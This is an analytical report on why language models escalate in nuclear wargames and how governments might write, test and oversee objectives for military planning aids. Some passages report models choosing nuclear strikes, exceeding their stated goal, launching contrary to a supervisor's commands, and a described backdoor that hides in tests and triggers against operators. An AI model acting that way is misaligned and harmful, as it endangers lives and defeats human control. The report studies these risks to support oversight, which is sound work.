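| Offer | Made | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 14 | 1 |
| Ceasefire | 46 | 3 |
| Ultimatum | 59 | 3 |

Nuclear launches decided 46 of the matches. The scoring made compromise a poor choice, so these launches don't necessarily mean that the models were hostile to compromise. A win earned 3 points, a draw 1, surrender to an ultimatum 0.5, and a defeat or mutual destruction 0.

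If fighting on could end only in victory or defeat, a player with probability p of winning could expect 3p points from it. Peace was worth 1 point, so it was better than fighting only when the player's chance of winning was below one in three. Surrender was better than fighting only when that chance was below one in six. An evenly matched player could expect 1.5 points from fighting and would have been foolish to accept peace.

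In Fearon's model, fighting leaves the two sides with less in total than a settlement would. Ricci's points reversed this, because a fight that someone won shared out 3 points and peace shared out 2. If someone was bound to win, the two sides' chances of winning added up to 1, so they could not both be below one in three. With accurate estimates, both sides would have preferred a draw only if the chance of mutual destruction was above one in three, and mutual destruction never happened in 54 matches.

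The one accepted peace offer supports this reading. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a working missile silo and 24 units of uranium, one short of what it needed for a bomb. It claimed to have 25 and offered GLM 5.2 a draw. GLM sensibly accepted, since it had only 11 units and would probably have lost. The offer seems to have been a mistake by DeepSeek, which gave up a likely 3 points for a certain 1. However, DeepSeek could not see GLM's uranium and may have been trying to avoid a simultaneous launch.

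Refusing a ceasefire was often reasonable too. A ceasefire stopped tank attacks for three turns but still allowed nuclear launches, which required more uranium than usual. Agreeing to a ceasefire therefore gave the opponent uninterrupted time to finish a bomb. Any pause in fighting that lets an enemy rearm creates the same commitment problem.

The ultimatums are harder to judge. Many players probably gave up half a point by refusing one and later losing. But they could not see the enemy's uranium or know that a launch was coming, so a refusal that looks stubborn in hindsight may have been reasonable. Ricci does not estimate each player's chance of winning when it refused, so we don't know how many refusals were mistakes.

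The instructions probably discouraged settlement as well. They began by giving the player the goal of destroying the enemy base, and two phrases in the version Ricci used encouraged early scouting and tank attacks. Researchers still dispute whether such goals or the models themselves cause most of the escalation in wargames. In *Age of LLM*, at least, the points alone made most refusals sensible. If a planning aid tested its plans in a simulator with similar points, the simulated enemies would almost never settle, whatever terms it offered.

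### "Quickly" and "by 30 June"

The evidence applies more directly to an instruction to end the war by a set date than to an instruction to end it "quickly". An instruction to end the war by 30 June creates a final turn if the planning aid evaluates its plans by the situation on that day. The word "quickly" alone makes every extra day of war count against a plan but creates no final turn, and none of these experiments tested that kind of pressure.

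Suppose a government fighting a border war tells its planning aid to recover a valley by 30 June, and on 25 June the neighbour still holds it. A steady campaign would probably recover the valley in August, while an attack on the neighbour's capital has a 20 percent chance of forcing a withdrawal within five days. If the objective counts only success by 30 June, the attack scores 20 percent and the campaign scores close to zero. The retaliation that would follow in July doesn't affect either score. Telling the planning aid to be cautious may help, but the scores will still favour the attack until the objective includes what happens after the deadline.

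A government may have a good reason to set a deadline, such as winter closing the mountain passes or an ally withdrawing its aircraft. It should then tell the planning aid what will change on that date. "We lose air support on 30 June" means that the war will be harder to fight afterwards, whereas "End the war by 30 June" makes a war that ends on 2 July a failure, however good the terms are.

The effect of a deadline also depends on whether the enemy knows it. In Chupilkin's games, both sides knew which period was last. The enemy cannot plan around a deadline given only to the planning aid, but if a president has announced it publicly, the enemy can hold out until the last week and demand better terms, or wait for the other side to leave.

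The 60 quiet days in the government's own termination criteria also have a known end, so the artillery zone and the agreed response to violations should remain in force after the 60 days.

### From player to adviser

In Payne's, Chupilkin's and Ricci's games, the models were in command, and nobody could reject a move, ask for another option or telephone the other side. The opponent was also a language model, so two models with the same bad habit could push each other to escalate in a way that neither would with a human opponent. Payne's models played assigned characters, one of them a dramatic risk-taker, which a planning aid would not normally do. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games between models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight.

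Jensen and colleagues gave models a role closer to an adviser's. Experts wrote 76 escalation scenarios, in which eight models, including GPT-5.2, advised a named country to choose one of five responses. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Zhipu's GLM. Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

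These rates and the much higher 95 percent in Payne's games measure different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games, which averaged about 16 turns with two players choosing each turn. If each of those 31 or so choices had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include it. A staff that consults a planning aid every day of a long crisis should consider the accumulated risk as well as the risk in one answer.

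The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, changing the order of the options each time, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could easily get different recommendations, and neither could tell from a single answer that the advice varied.

None of these experiments included a human decision-maker, who might catch a reckless recommendation or might trust it because it came with a confident explanation. If a planning aid never proposed a concession, as Payne's models never did, the commander might never see the course of action that would have started negotiations.

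## Whether the stated objective or the model causes the escalation

If a planning aid keeps recommending escalation, the headquarters using it can rewrite the objective or change the model. Which change helps depends on the cause. Researchers disagree about why language models escalate in wargames and have offered three explanations.

Payne attributes the escalation largely to the models, which he thinks have distinct strategic personalities. Before his nuclear games, he and a colleague had language models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Over almost 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it ruined them, and Anthropic's Claude was more flexible. Payne saw striking parallels in the nuclear games, although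 those used newer versions of the models. GPT-5.2's sharp change under a deadline fits this account only if a personality includes how a model reacts to pressure.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the text models learn from is a plausible cause of the escalation, but they have not tested this. Classic writers on nuclear strategy such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn mostly analysed threats and resolve. Few authors have written about how to stop a nuclear war after limited use, or how to tolerate a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. The private discussions in which officials question those threats seldom reach the training data.

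League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggest that the game itself may cause the escalation by giving players an objective that rewards it.

These explanations overlap. Training text and the later training in which developers reward the answers they prefer both help form a model's dispositions, and an objective has an effect only through a model that pursues it. A useful test therefore changes one factor, holds the others constant and measures how much the escalation changes.

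### What the early wargames told their players

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had copies of a single language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, a country could take up to three of 27 actions, which ranged from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack, and send any number of messages.

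The researchers based the countries on real ones and gave each a set of goals. Purple was to promote peace and the prosperity of its members. Orange was to regain its historic borders "by all available means", including military intervention. Each country also had ratings out of ten for aggression and willingness to use force, and Orange scored ten on both. The players' instructions therefore contained a conflict even in the "neutral" scenario, which began without an attack.

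Rivera and colleagues ran five models ten times in each of three scenarios and scored every action, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Every model's average score was above zero on the first day, and none fell significantly over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and of Llama 2's, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The scoring makes mild behaviour look worse than it is, because forming an alliance adds 4 points and a country needs two de-escalatory actions to cancel them.

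They also reran the neutral scenario without the goals on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Average escalation did not change significantly for any of them, although GPT-3.5 chose violent and nuclear actions less often. This is mostly evidence against the objective causing the escalation. But the countries kept their histories, which described their rivalries, so a model could still infer roughly what Orange wanted. Ten runs per model could also easily miss a moderate effect.

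Another comparison supports the idea that the model affects escalation. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Given the same goals and menu of actions, it used nuclear strikes for about 7 percent of its actions in the neutral scenario. The explanation it generated for one full nuclear attack was "I just want to have peace in the world."

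*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the advice that national-security experts and three OpenAI models gave the US president in a simulated crisis with China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and the models simulated similar teams in separate games. The president gave three priorities, in order: protect the lives of US service members, minimise damage to the carrier strike group, and avoid escalating the crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine.

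The researchers then ran the models without the priorities. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with the priorities than without them, and made more use of a new automated weapon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often with the priorities, but they were less likely to order forces to hold fire. These differences appeared only in the first of the game's two moves. Avoiding escalation was last on the list, so the models may have been following the president's ranking. A planner's list of aims may therefore not restrain the model overall, even if it ends with "avoid escalation".

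Describing the simulated advisers' characters had no such effect. Lamparth and colleagues described every member of a team as a strict pacifist in some games and as an aggressive sociopath in others, and found no significant difference in what the teams did.

### League and Dawson's border crisis

League and Dawson began with two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, in a military crisis over a long-standing border dispute. Language models played both sides, set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. Over several turns they avoided war, but they staged demonstrations of nuclear weapons short of operational use.

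League and Dawson had expected more escalation, so they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, which tilted the balance slightly in its favour. The two sides again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third set-up, League and Dawson gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

They ran each set-up only a few times and say the results cannot settle the question. A model that used nuclear weapons in 30 percent of games would have about a one in three chance of using none in three games. They do not name the model or report how many runs ended in nuclear use.

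League and Dawson's games also differ from Payne's in at least two ways. Payne's players chose from a fixed menu and competed under rules that decided a winner, whereas League and Dawson's players wrote free-form moves and had no assigned goal in the first two set-ups. Either difference could explain why Payne saw so much more nuclear use. But League and Dawson used free-form moves throughout, so the change in their third set-up suggests that the goal matters, although the evidence comes from only a few runs.

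The wording of that goal probably mattered too. "On its terms" rules out a compromise, so the result does not show that every objective would make a model escalate. If League and Dawson had told Red to find a settlement that Blue would also sign, Red might have kept looking for one instead of escalating.

### Changing the wording but not the game

Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tested how eight recent models respond when a prompt describes a crisis differently. The models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over American efforts to acquire Greenland. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, four of which counted as escalation: military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave or weaken an alliance. Players chose escalatory actions 10.7 percent of the time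 under the basic prompt and 28.6 percent of the time under a prompt framed around possible American coercion.

All eight models escalated more under the coercive framing, but by very different amounts. Under the basic prompt, they scored between 0.053 and 0.089 on the paper's escalation scale. Under the coercive framing, scores ranged from 0.077 for Claude Opus 4.7 to 0.248 for Kimi K2.6. The models' dispositions therefore made little difference until the prompt used coercive wording, and a headquarters that tested them only with the basic prompt would have thought them nearly interchangeable.

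In a separate set of games, the prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination. The escalation rate was 10.9 percent, almost the same as the basic rate, so the legal language did not increase escalation. Adl and Williams conclude that legal language can offset the effect of coercive framing, but this comparison does not show that it would do so when both are in the same prompt.

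The paper's own check classifies 317 of the 2,572 English-language games as the output of a mock program and another 70 as uncertain. The reported sample size shows that the main results include these 387 games, about 15 percent of the total. If they were spread evenly across the prompts, they could not have produced the whole increase of 18 percentage points, even if they had gone from no escalation to only escalation. The direction of the result is therefore probably right, but the exact percentages may not be. The check could not confirm that any of the Danish or Chinese games were real.

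In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) ran a smaller experiment that repeated Rivera's neutral scenario with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They kept the players' goals and menu of actions the same. In the original game, each model wrote private thoughts about its country's situation before acting. Elbaum and Panter changed what the model was told to think about, added text to the prompt, or made the model's output less random.

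| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Add a 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for thoughts on balancing aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the output almost free of randomness | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear strikes disappeared when players were asked to think about de-escalation, although escalation still rose during the game. Neither the model nor the countries' goals had changed, so neither can determine the level of escalation alone. But asking a player to think about de-escalation arguably gives it another objective. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their original goals, so some of those that escalated less may have neglected their goals.

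None of the three explanations predicts the effect of randomness. A language model selects each word from a range of likely ones, and reducing the randomness keeps it close to the most likely word. Escalation fell by almost half when randomness was reduced, which suggests that part of it came from less likely choices. In a long game, one such choice can provoke a response from every other player.

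### What the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark can separate

Jensen and colleagues kept each crisis the same while changing the model, the country it advised or a few sentences of framing, so they could isolate the effect of each.

The choice of model clearly mattered in the escalation scenarios, where 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly. But the models can't be neatly labeled hawkish or dovish, because one that was restrained in one kind of decision was not always restrained in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

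The country a model advised affected its answers more than the framing did. On average, 31 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 percent when it advised the United States. The framing sentences raised that share by at most 8 percentage points for any model. The scenarios did not describe North Korea's policies, so the models must have relied on what they had learned about the country in training. That knowledge may sometimes be accurate and relevant. In a sample the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

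Jensen and colleagues also checked whether the menu forced the models' choices by adding "None of the above" to a tenth of the scenarios. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across all the benchmark's subjects, the models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one of two reviewers matched 28 of these to the same model's usual answer. Of the 12 that neither reviewer matched, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards force. A menu seems to have a modest effect on a single answer, though it could matter more over many turns, when each choice affects the next.

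The benchmark does not vary the adviser's goal, so it cannot test League and Dawson's explanation. It also cannot show why the models differ, because it has no human answers for comparison and the models' developers do not disclose their training data.

### The same order to win in different languages

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) kept the objective fixed and changed the language of the prompt. Nine models advised Alpha, a nuclear-armed country competing for a resource with Beta, which had no nuclear weapons. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected the adviser "to WIN", which meant that Alpha had to control more of the resource than Beta at the end. Alpha could win immediately with a nuclear launch, and Beta could not retaliate. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics.

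Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so each model made one decision, in the last round. In one version Alpha was losing and could win only by launching. In another the two sides were level, and in a third Alpha was so far ahead that it would win without launching. Each model played each version 30 times per language. The table shows how often four of the models launched, with the English rate first.

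| Model | Alpha losing | Sides level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

The difference between languages is the best evidence here that training text matters. In a further test with Alpha far ahead, Touchent gave Sonnet the English prompt but told it which language to reason in. Sonnet launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and lost lives, which the prompt did not mention. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons reflects the memory of the atomic bombings. That cannot be the whole explanation, because French prompts also reduced Sonnet's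 launches to zero when Alpha was far ahead.

The objective still had a strong effect. Sonnet launched in 90 percent of the Japanese runs when launching was the only way to win. The model also mattered. GPT-5.2 and four others launched in most runs under every condition, although they had presumably learned from Japanese text too. Claude Opus translated the prompts, which might have influenced the Claude results, but Gemini Pro showed a similar drop in one version.

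Sonnet also went beyond its stated objective. In one English run with Alpha far ahead, its output acknowledged that Alpha had already won on points, but it launched because "the mission is to maximize control". Its orders were only to finish with more than Beta. An objective that specified how much was enough would have left less room for this mistake.

League and Dawson saw training text influence the model more crudely in a separate set of Napoleonic wargames. France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier in the game, and the model seemed to be repeating history instead of reasoning about its position.

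Other evidence fits Panda and Reddie's version of the explanation less well. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that students had used in exercises on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. All six chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first, but the reasons they gave were mainly cooperation, stability and reducing risk. If coercive literature were driving the choices, more of the reasons would probably sound coercive. But developers may have trained the models to describe almost any choice in agreeable language. The students also escalated between rounds, so some of the increase probably came from the exercise.

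### An experiment with four combinations

League and Dawson propose an experiment to test the effect of the objective directly, using one fixed version of one model in one scenario. The players would receive a goal in some runs and set their own in others. In each case, they would either choose moves from a menu or describe them freely. The expected levels of escalation in the four combinations depend on which explanation is right.

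| Main cause | Goal, menu | Goal, free-form | No goal, menu | No goal, free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's dispositions | High | High | High | High |
| Training text | High | High, perhaps highest | High | High, perhaps highest |
| Objective | High | High | Low | Low |
| Menu | High | Low | High | Low |

If the training-text explanation is right, free-form moves might lead to more escalation, because a model without a menu has to draw its options from its training text. The experiment has to include the menu, even though it is not one of the three main explanations, because it is the other known difference between Payne's games and League and Dawson's.

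Existing studies hint at the result for each combination. Nuclear use was frequent in Payne's games, which combined a menu with rules for winning. League and Dawson's players, who made free-form moves, used nuclear weapons when Red had a goal and avoided war when neither side did. In Rivera's rerun, the nearest match to a menu without a goal, removing the goals left average escalation about the same. The first three results fit the explanation that the objective causes escalation, but the last does not. The studies used different models, scenarios and definitions of escalation, so one cannot simply combine their results.

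The answer may well be a mixture. Suppose, with invented figures, that nuclear use occurred in these shares of games:

| | Menu | Free-form |
|---|---|---|
| Goal given | 80% | 60% |
| No goal | 20% | 10% |

Giving the players a goal adds 60 percentage points with a menu and 50 without one, an average of 55. The menu adds 20 points with a goal and 10 without one, an average of 15. The objective would therefore be the main cause, but the 10 percent that remains with neither a goal nor a menu would need another explanation.

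League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. With 100 runs in each combination, a measured rate near 50 percent would be accurate to within about ten percentage points. More runs would make the figure more precise, but only for that model and scenario.

For the test to be fair, the games without a stated goal must not imply one. If the rules award victory for territory, as Payne's did, a model can infer that it should take territory. The researchers should also compare different goals, such as "resolve the dispute on your terms" and "reach a settlement that both governments will keep", to show whether escalation comes from having any objective or from what the objective requires. The latter matters more to someone writing an objective for a planning aid.

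This experiment could not distinguish a model's dispositions from the effects of its training text, because either would produce high escalation in all four combinations and a fixed model has only one training history. Researchers could address this by taking an open model, which others are allowed to modify, and training one copy further on writing about deterrence and another on writing about negotiation and war termination. If the text matters, the two copies should play the same games differently.

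League and Dawson also want to repeat the work on several models, preferably ones researchers can store on their own computers, so that a supplier's update cannot change a model partway through. This would exclude many of the most advanced commercial models. Decision-makers may be using those models, so they would need a separate comparison.

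## Writing, testing and revising the objective

Researchers may take years to settle whether objectives or models cause most of the escalation, but a headquarters already using a planning aid has to give it an objective now. For the border war, someone has to expand the government's three termination criteria and the commander's intent into a text that software can apply and people can check.

### A specification for the border war

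The head of government might sign the following text. Its numbers are only illustrative.

> 1. Purpose: to get the neighbour's forces out of the valley on terms that its leaders will sign and keep.
> 2. End: the war ends when the government confirms three things. First, no foreign troops, and no militia that the neighbour arms or pays, remain on our side of the pre-war border, and no foreign artillery remains within 30 km of it on the other side. Second, the neighbour's president and its military chief have both signed a ceasefire that names the monitors and sets out what happens after a violation. Third, for 60 days after the signing, monitors with access to the whole valley record no attack across the border, and our investigators trace no attack on our computer networks to the neighbour. The artillery zone and the response to violations stay in force after the 60 days.
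> 3. Limits: reject any plan that attacks the neighbour's leaders or its water or power supplies, includes an attack that our legal advisers have ruled out, or takes the fighting more than 30 km beyond the border. List every other attack separately for legal review. Keep the total chance that the neighbour's ally joins the war at or below 2 percent, including risks we have already taken.
> 4. Priorities: of the remaining plans, keep those whose chance of meeting every condition in line 2 is within five percentage points of the highest. Among these, prefer fewer expected deaths. If deaths are about equal, prefer an earlier end.
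> 5. Measures of progress: report each week on the neighbour's written terms, who answers our messages and how quickly, and whether its units keep local truces. Do not rank plans by these measures.
> 6. Refer to the government: any offer to withdraw, any sign that the president and the generals disagree, any plan in which more than 400 of our soldiers are likely to die, and any case in which no plan passes line 3.
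> 7. Expiry: these instructions lapse 30 days after signature, or at once if the government changes its aims. Operations need not finish by then. After the instructions lapse, do not rank plans.

| Line | Failure it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The aid follows a later line to the letter when events have made it pointless | Prose leaves room for different readings |
| End | A truce that leaves a militia in the valley counts as peace | Confirming it takes months and a willing third country |
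| Limits | A fast plan cuts off a city's water or widens the war | Some plans that would have worked never appear |
| Priorities | A few days saved outweigh hundreds of deaths | Ministers have to rank their aims in writing |
| Measures of progress | Plans chase numbers that the neighbour can fake | Rankings react slowly to real progress |
| Referral | The aid settles a political question by default | Planning waits while ministers decide |
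| Expiry | The aid keeps planning for an aim that the government has dropped | Planning stops if nobody renews the text in time |

Line 2 covers militias and attacks on computer networks, which the original criteria omitted. But investigators often cannot prove who attacked a network, so a government that wanted to prolong the war could always point to another suspicious intrusion.

The 2 percent risk allowance in line 3 has to cover the whole war. If the staff adopted a new plan every week and each could carry a 2 percent risk, the total after 13 weeks would be 1 − 0.98¹³, or about 23 percent. The staff therefore deducts each week's risk from what remains of the allowance. If it runs out while the fighting continues, the staff refers the question back to ministers under line 6.

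The figure of 400 deaths in line 6 settles a question that the commander's intent left open. At that figure the aid must ask the government, which may still approve the plan. Line 7 sets a date for the instructions but does not limit the length of the war. The text makes this explicit because an aid that mistook the date for a deadline for ending the war could start favouring last-minute gambles.

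A precise text is more dangerous than a vague one if stolen. A neighbouring state that stole it would learn which targets were safe and how many deaths would make the government reconsider. The government can reduce the damage by leaving out its fallback terms, the least it would accept in negotiations.

### Four ways to combine aims

Line 3 sets limits and line 4 sets an order of priority. A developer could instead give each aim a weight, or show the commander several plans without ranking them. These methods can produce different answers from identical forecasts. Suppose the staff has four plans for the border war, again with invented figures:

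| Plan | Chance of meeting all conditions | Expected deaths | Days | Chance the ally joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the supply road | 70% | 300 | 90 | 1% |
| Storm the towns | 72% | 900 | 40 | 3% |
| Outflank from the north | 60% | 500 | 50 | 1.5% |
| Blockade and talk | 55% | 100 | 180 | 0.5% |

A scoring function could start with the chance of success in percentage points, then subtract 1 point for every 50 deaths and 1 point for every 4 days. Storming the towns then scores 72 − 18 − 10 = 44, which beats cutting the supply road at 70 − 6 − 22.5 = 41.5. If the function instead subtracts 1 point for every 10 days, cutting the road wins by 55 to 50. A weighted score takes every difference into account and always gives an answer, and it suits things that people would trade, such as fuel and time. But under the first version of this formula, ending the war one day sooner justifies 12 extra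 deaths, and few ministers would approve the formula if they saw that trade stated explicitly.

A strict priority order compares plans on the most important aim and uses the next aim only to break ties. Nobody has to decide how many days a life is worth, and a minister can read the order and object to it. But even a tiny difference on the first aim decides which plan is chosen. Storming is chosen again, by 72 to 70, and its 600 extra deaths are not considered because the plans did not tie on the first aim.

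Treating small differences in success rate as ties helps, but a careless version of the rule can rank plans in a circle. Take three plans with success rates of 70, 74 and 78 percent and expected deaths of 100, 200 and 300. If gaps under five points count as ties, the first plan beats the second and the second beats the third because each has fewer expected deaths, but the third beats the first on success rate. Line 4 avoids this by comparing every plan with the one that has the highest success rate. In the main example, it keeps only storming and cutting the road, and then chooses cutting the road because it has fewer expected deaths.

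A 2 percent limit on the probability of disaster rules out storming before the options are compared, however fast it is, because storming has a 3 percent chance of bringing in the ally. But the limit treats a 1.9 percent risk the same as a 0.1 percent risk, and it gives great influence to whoever supplies the estimate. If an optimistic analyst changed the 3 percent to 2, storming would return to the list.

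The aid could also drop only those plans that another plan matches or beats in every column, and show the rest unranked. Here all four would remain. This approach is close to Denzel's advice to give commanders several drafts with an explanation of where each fails, and it suits choices that depend on values nobody has settled. But the more aims there are, the fewer plans drop out, and a tired commander with 20 plans may choose the first one listed.

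The specification first applies limits, then ranks the remaining plans by a priority order. A headquarters can gain some of the benefit of the unranked list by showing, beside the top plan, the remaining plan that does best in each column.

### Evidence that instructions change behaviour

Careful wording helps only if the model acts on it, and Elbaum and Panter found some evidence that a model can. A prompt to consider de-escalation cut the average escalation score of their small model, Mistral-7B, by 57 percent, and a planning prompt cut it by 28 percent. Each prompt added fewer than 50 words to about 1,800. They chose Mistral-7B as a hard test because they expected it to escalate more readily than larger models with more safety training.

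The experiment did not score the countries' success, and only the planning prompt mentioned their objectives. The planning prompt is therefore closer to what a government would want, because an aid could also reduce escalation by giving up the valley. But Elbaum and Panter report a statistically significant reduction in escalation for the de-escalation prompt and not for the planning prompt.

They ran each version ten times, which is too few to show much about nuclear use. With the original prompt, players averaged 0.08 nuclear actions each per game, or about six in total across eight players and ten games. With the de-escalation prompt, they took none. If the six occurred in five different games, the drop is convincing. But if they all occurred in one game, another ten games with the original prompt would have had about a 35 percent chance of containing none.

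The evidence for newer models is mixed. All eight recent models that Adl and Williams tested escalated more under coercive framing, so wording still matters. But *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5. In simulations, these models took catastrophic actions nobody had asked for, in some cases launching nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent this. Neither study included Elbaum and Panter's prompts, so a headquarters would have to test those on its own model.

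A model that can ignore a direct command can also ignore line 3, so a separate, simple program should check the limits, much as a rule-based checker does in the Chinese air-attack planner IFPV. Such a program can reject a plan whose target list includes a power station or a point 40 km beyond the border, but it cannot detect whether a risk estimated at 2 percent is really 6 percent.

### Testing one line at a time

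To test the specification, the staff writes a set of scenarios and runs them all on one version of one model, using the full text. It then changes only one line and runs the same scenarios again on the same version. If attacks on the water supply appear only after the staff deletes line 3, the line works. If deleting it changes nothing, the line may be redundant, or no scenario may have made such an attack useful.

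An objective with seven lines, each present or absent, has 128 possible versions. Removing one line at a time takes only eight versions, counting the full text, but can miss interactions between lines. For example, the expiry date might be harmless while line 4 is in place but lead the aid to propose gambles without it. The staff should test any pair of lines it suspects of interacting, and should always run the full text again after a change.

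Averages can hide the runs that matter most. Suppose plans average 300 expected deaths under one wording of the objective and 290 under another, but two of the second wording's worst runs propose flooding a town. People have to read the worst runs to find such plans, because a score doesn't show harms it doesn't measure.

Detecting rare failures takes many test runs. If the aid recommends something disastrous with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no disasters in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 1 percent, that chance is 37 percent for 100 runs and 4.9 percent for 300. Testers therefore need about 300 runs without a disaster to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent.

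| Runs without a disaster | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

When the number of runs is large, dividing 3 by that number gives nearly the same answer. A test that allows one disaster needs about 470 runs to support the 1 percent claim. Testing all eight versions 300 times each would take 2,400 runs.

Testing many wordings makes a clean result less reliable. If ten wordings each have a true failure rate of 1 percent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them passes 300 runs without a disaster. The staff should set aside some scenarios and use them only to test the final text.

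Even a clean result applies only to the scenarios tested. Three hundred runs in which the neighbour fights on don't show how the aid would respond to an offer to withdraw. The test also measures how often the aid makes bad recommendations, not how likely the war is to go badly. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests and acts against its operators only when a particular trigger appears. Ordinary runs would not reveal this unless one happened to include the trigger.

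### What human approval can catch

Reviewers are good at catching visible faults in a plan. They may know that a warehouse on the target list became a school last year, or that an ally's troops are not allowed to cross a certain line. They can ask who is supposed to arrange the ceasefire on day 40.

They are much less able to notice what is missing. As Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue, decision-support systems shape the set of choices before a person sees it. Suppose the aid drafts 40 plans for the border war and shows the commander three. If it discarded a workable plan for a monitored withdrawal because its map was outdated, even a perfect review of the three would not recover that plan. Checking five of the 37 discarded plans at random would find it only about 14 percent of the time.

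The aid can give a reason for every rejection and show the rejected plan that scored best on each aim. A more independent check is to have a few officers draft their own plan before they see the aid's. This takes staff time, but it doesn't rely on the software to show what it left out, and it keeps the officers in practice.

Reviewers can also miss a wrong estimate that looks reasonable. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model may produce the answers operators want, such as too low an estimate of civilian deaths when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They also say people check less when a system combines several steps of analysis into one recommendation. They want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement that involves such a system and to preserve the model's written reasoning. Both would help a later investigation, although the written reasoning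 may not show how the model reached its answer.

A headquarters can measure how well its reviewers do by planting plans with known faults. If each reviewer misses three in ten, two working independently would both miss about one in eleven. The real figure would be higher, because two people reading the same summary on the same screen will often overlook the same fault. CSET recommends certifying units regularly, recording mistakes by both the software and its users, and having commanders decide when and where their forces may use an aid. A commander could, for example, allow an aid for planning supply routes but suspend it during ceasefire talks.

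### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use. Rosen and Anderson-Samways claim that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, including those that rank courses of action.

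The January 2023 text supports them on planning aids. The directive covers weapon systems, and paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so a program that drafts campaign plans for a staff to approve would not fall under it. However, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying potential targets and prioritising the ones an operator has selected, so the directive might cover a targeting program tied closely to a weapon.

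The directive sets ethical principles and assigns testing duties for AI in weapons, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes too far in reporting that the directive does not cover the use of AI or specific ways of testing it. Planning aids are also subject to other rules, including the law of war, and a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

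The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. Public reports do not show whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days. The memorandum also called for a separate policy on AI in national security systems, which could cover planning aids even if the directive never does. The memorandum requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can shape its behaviour to pursue given objectives, but it does not specify who should write or approve those objectives.

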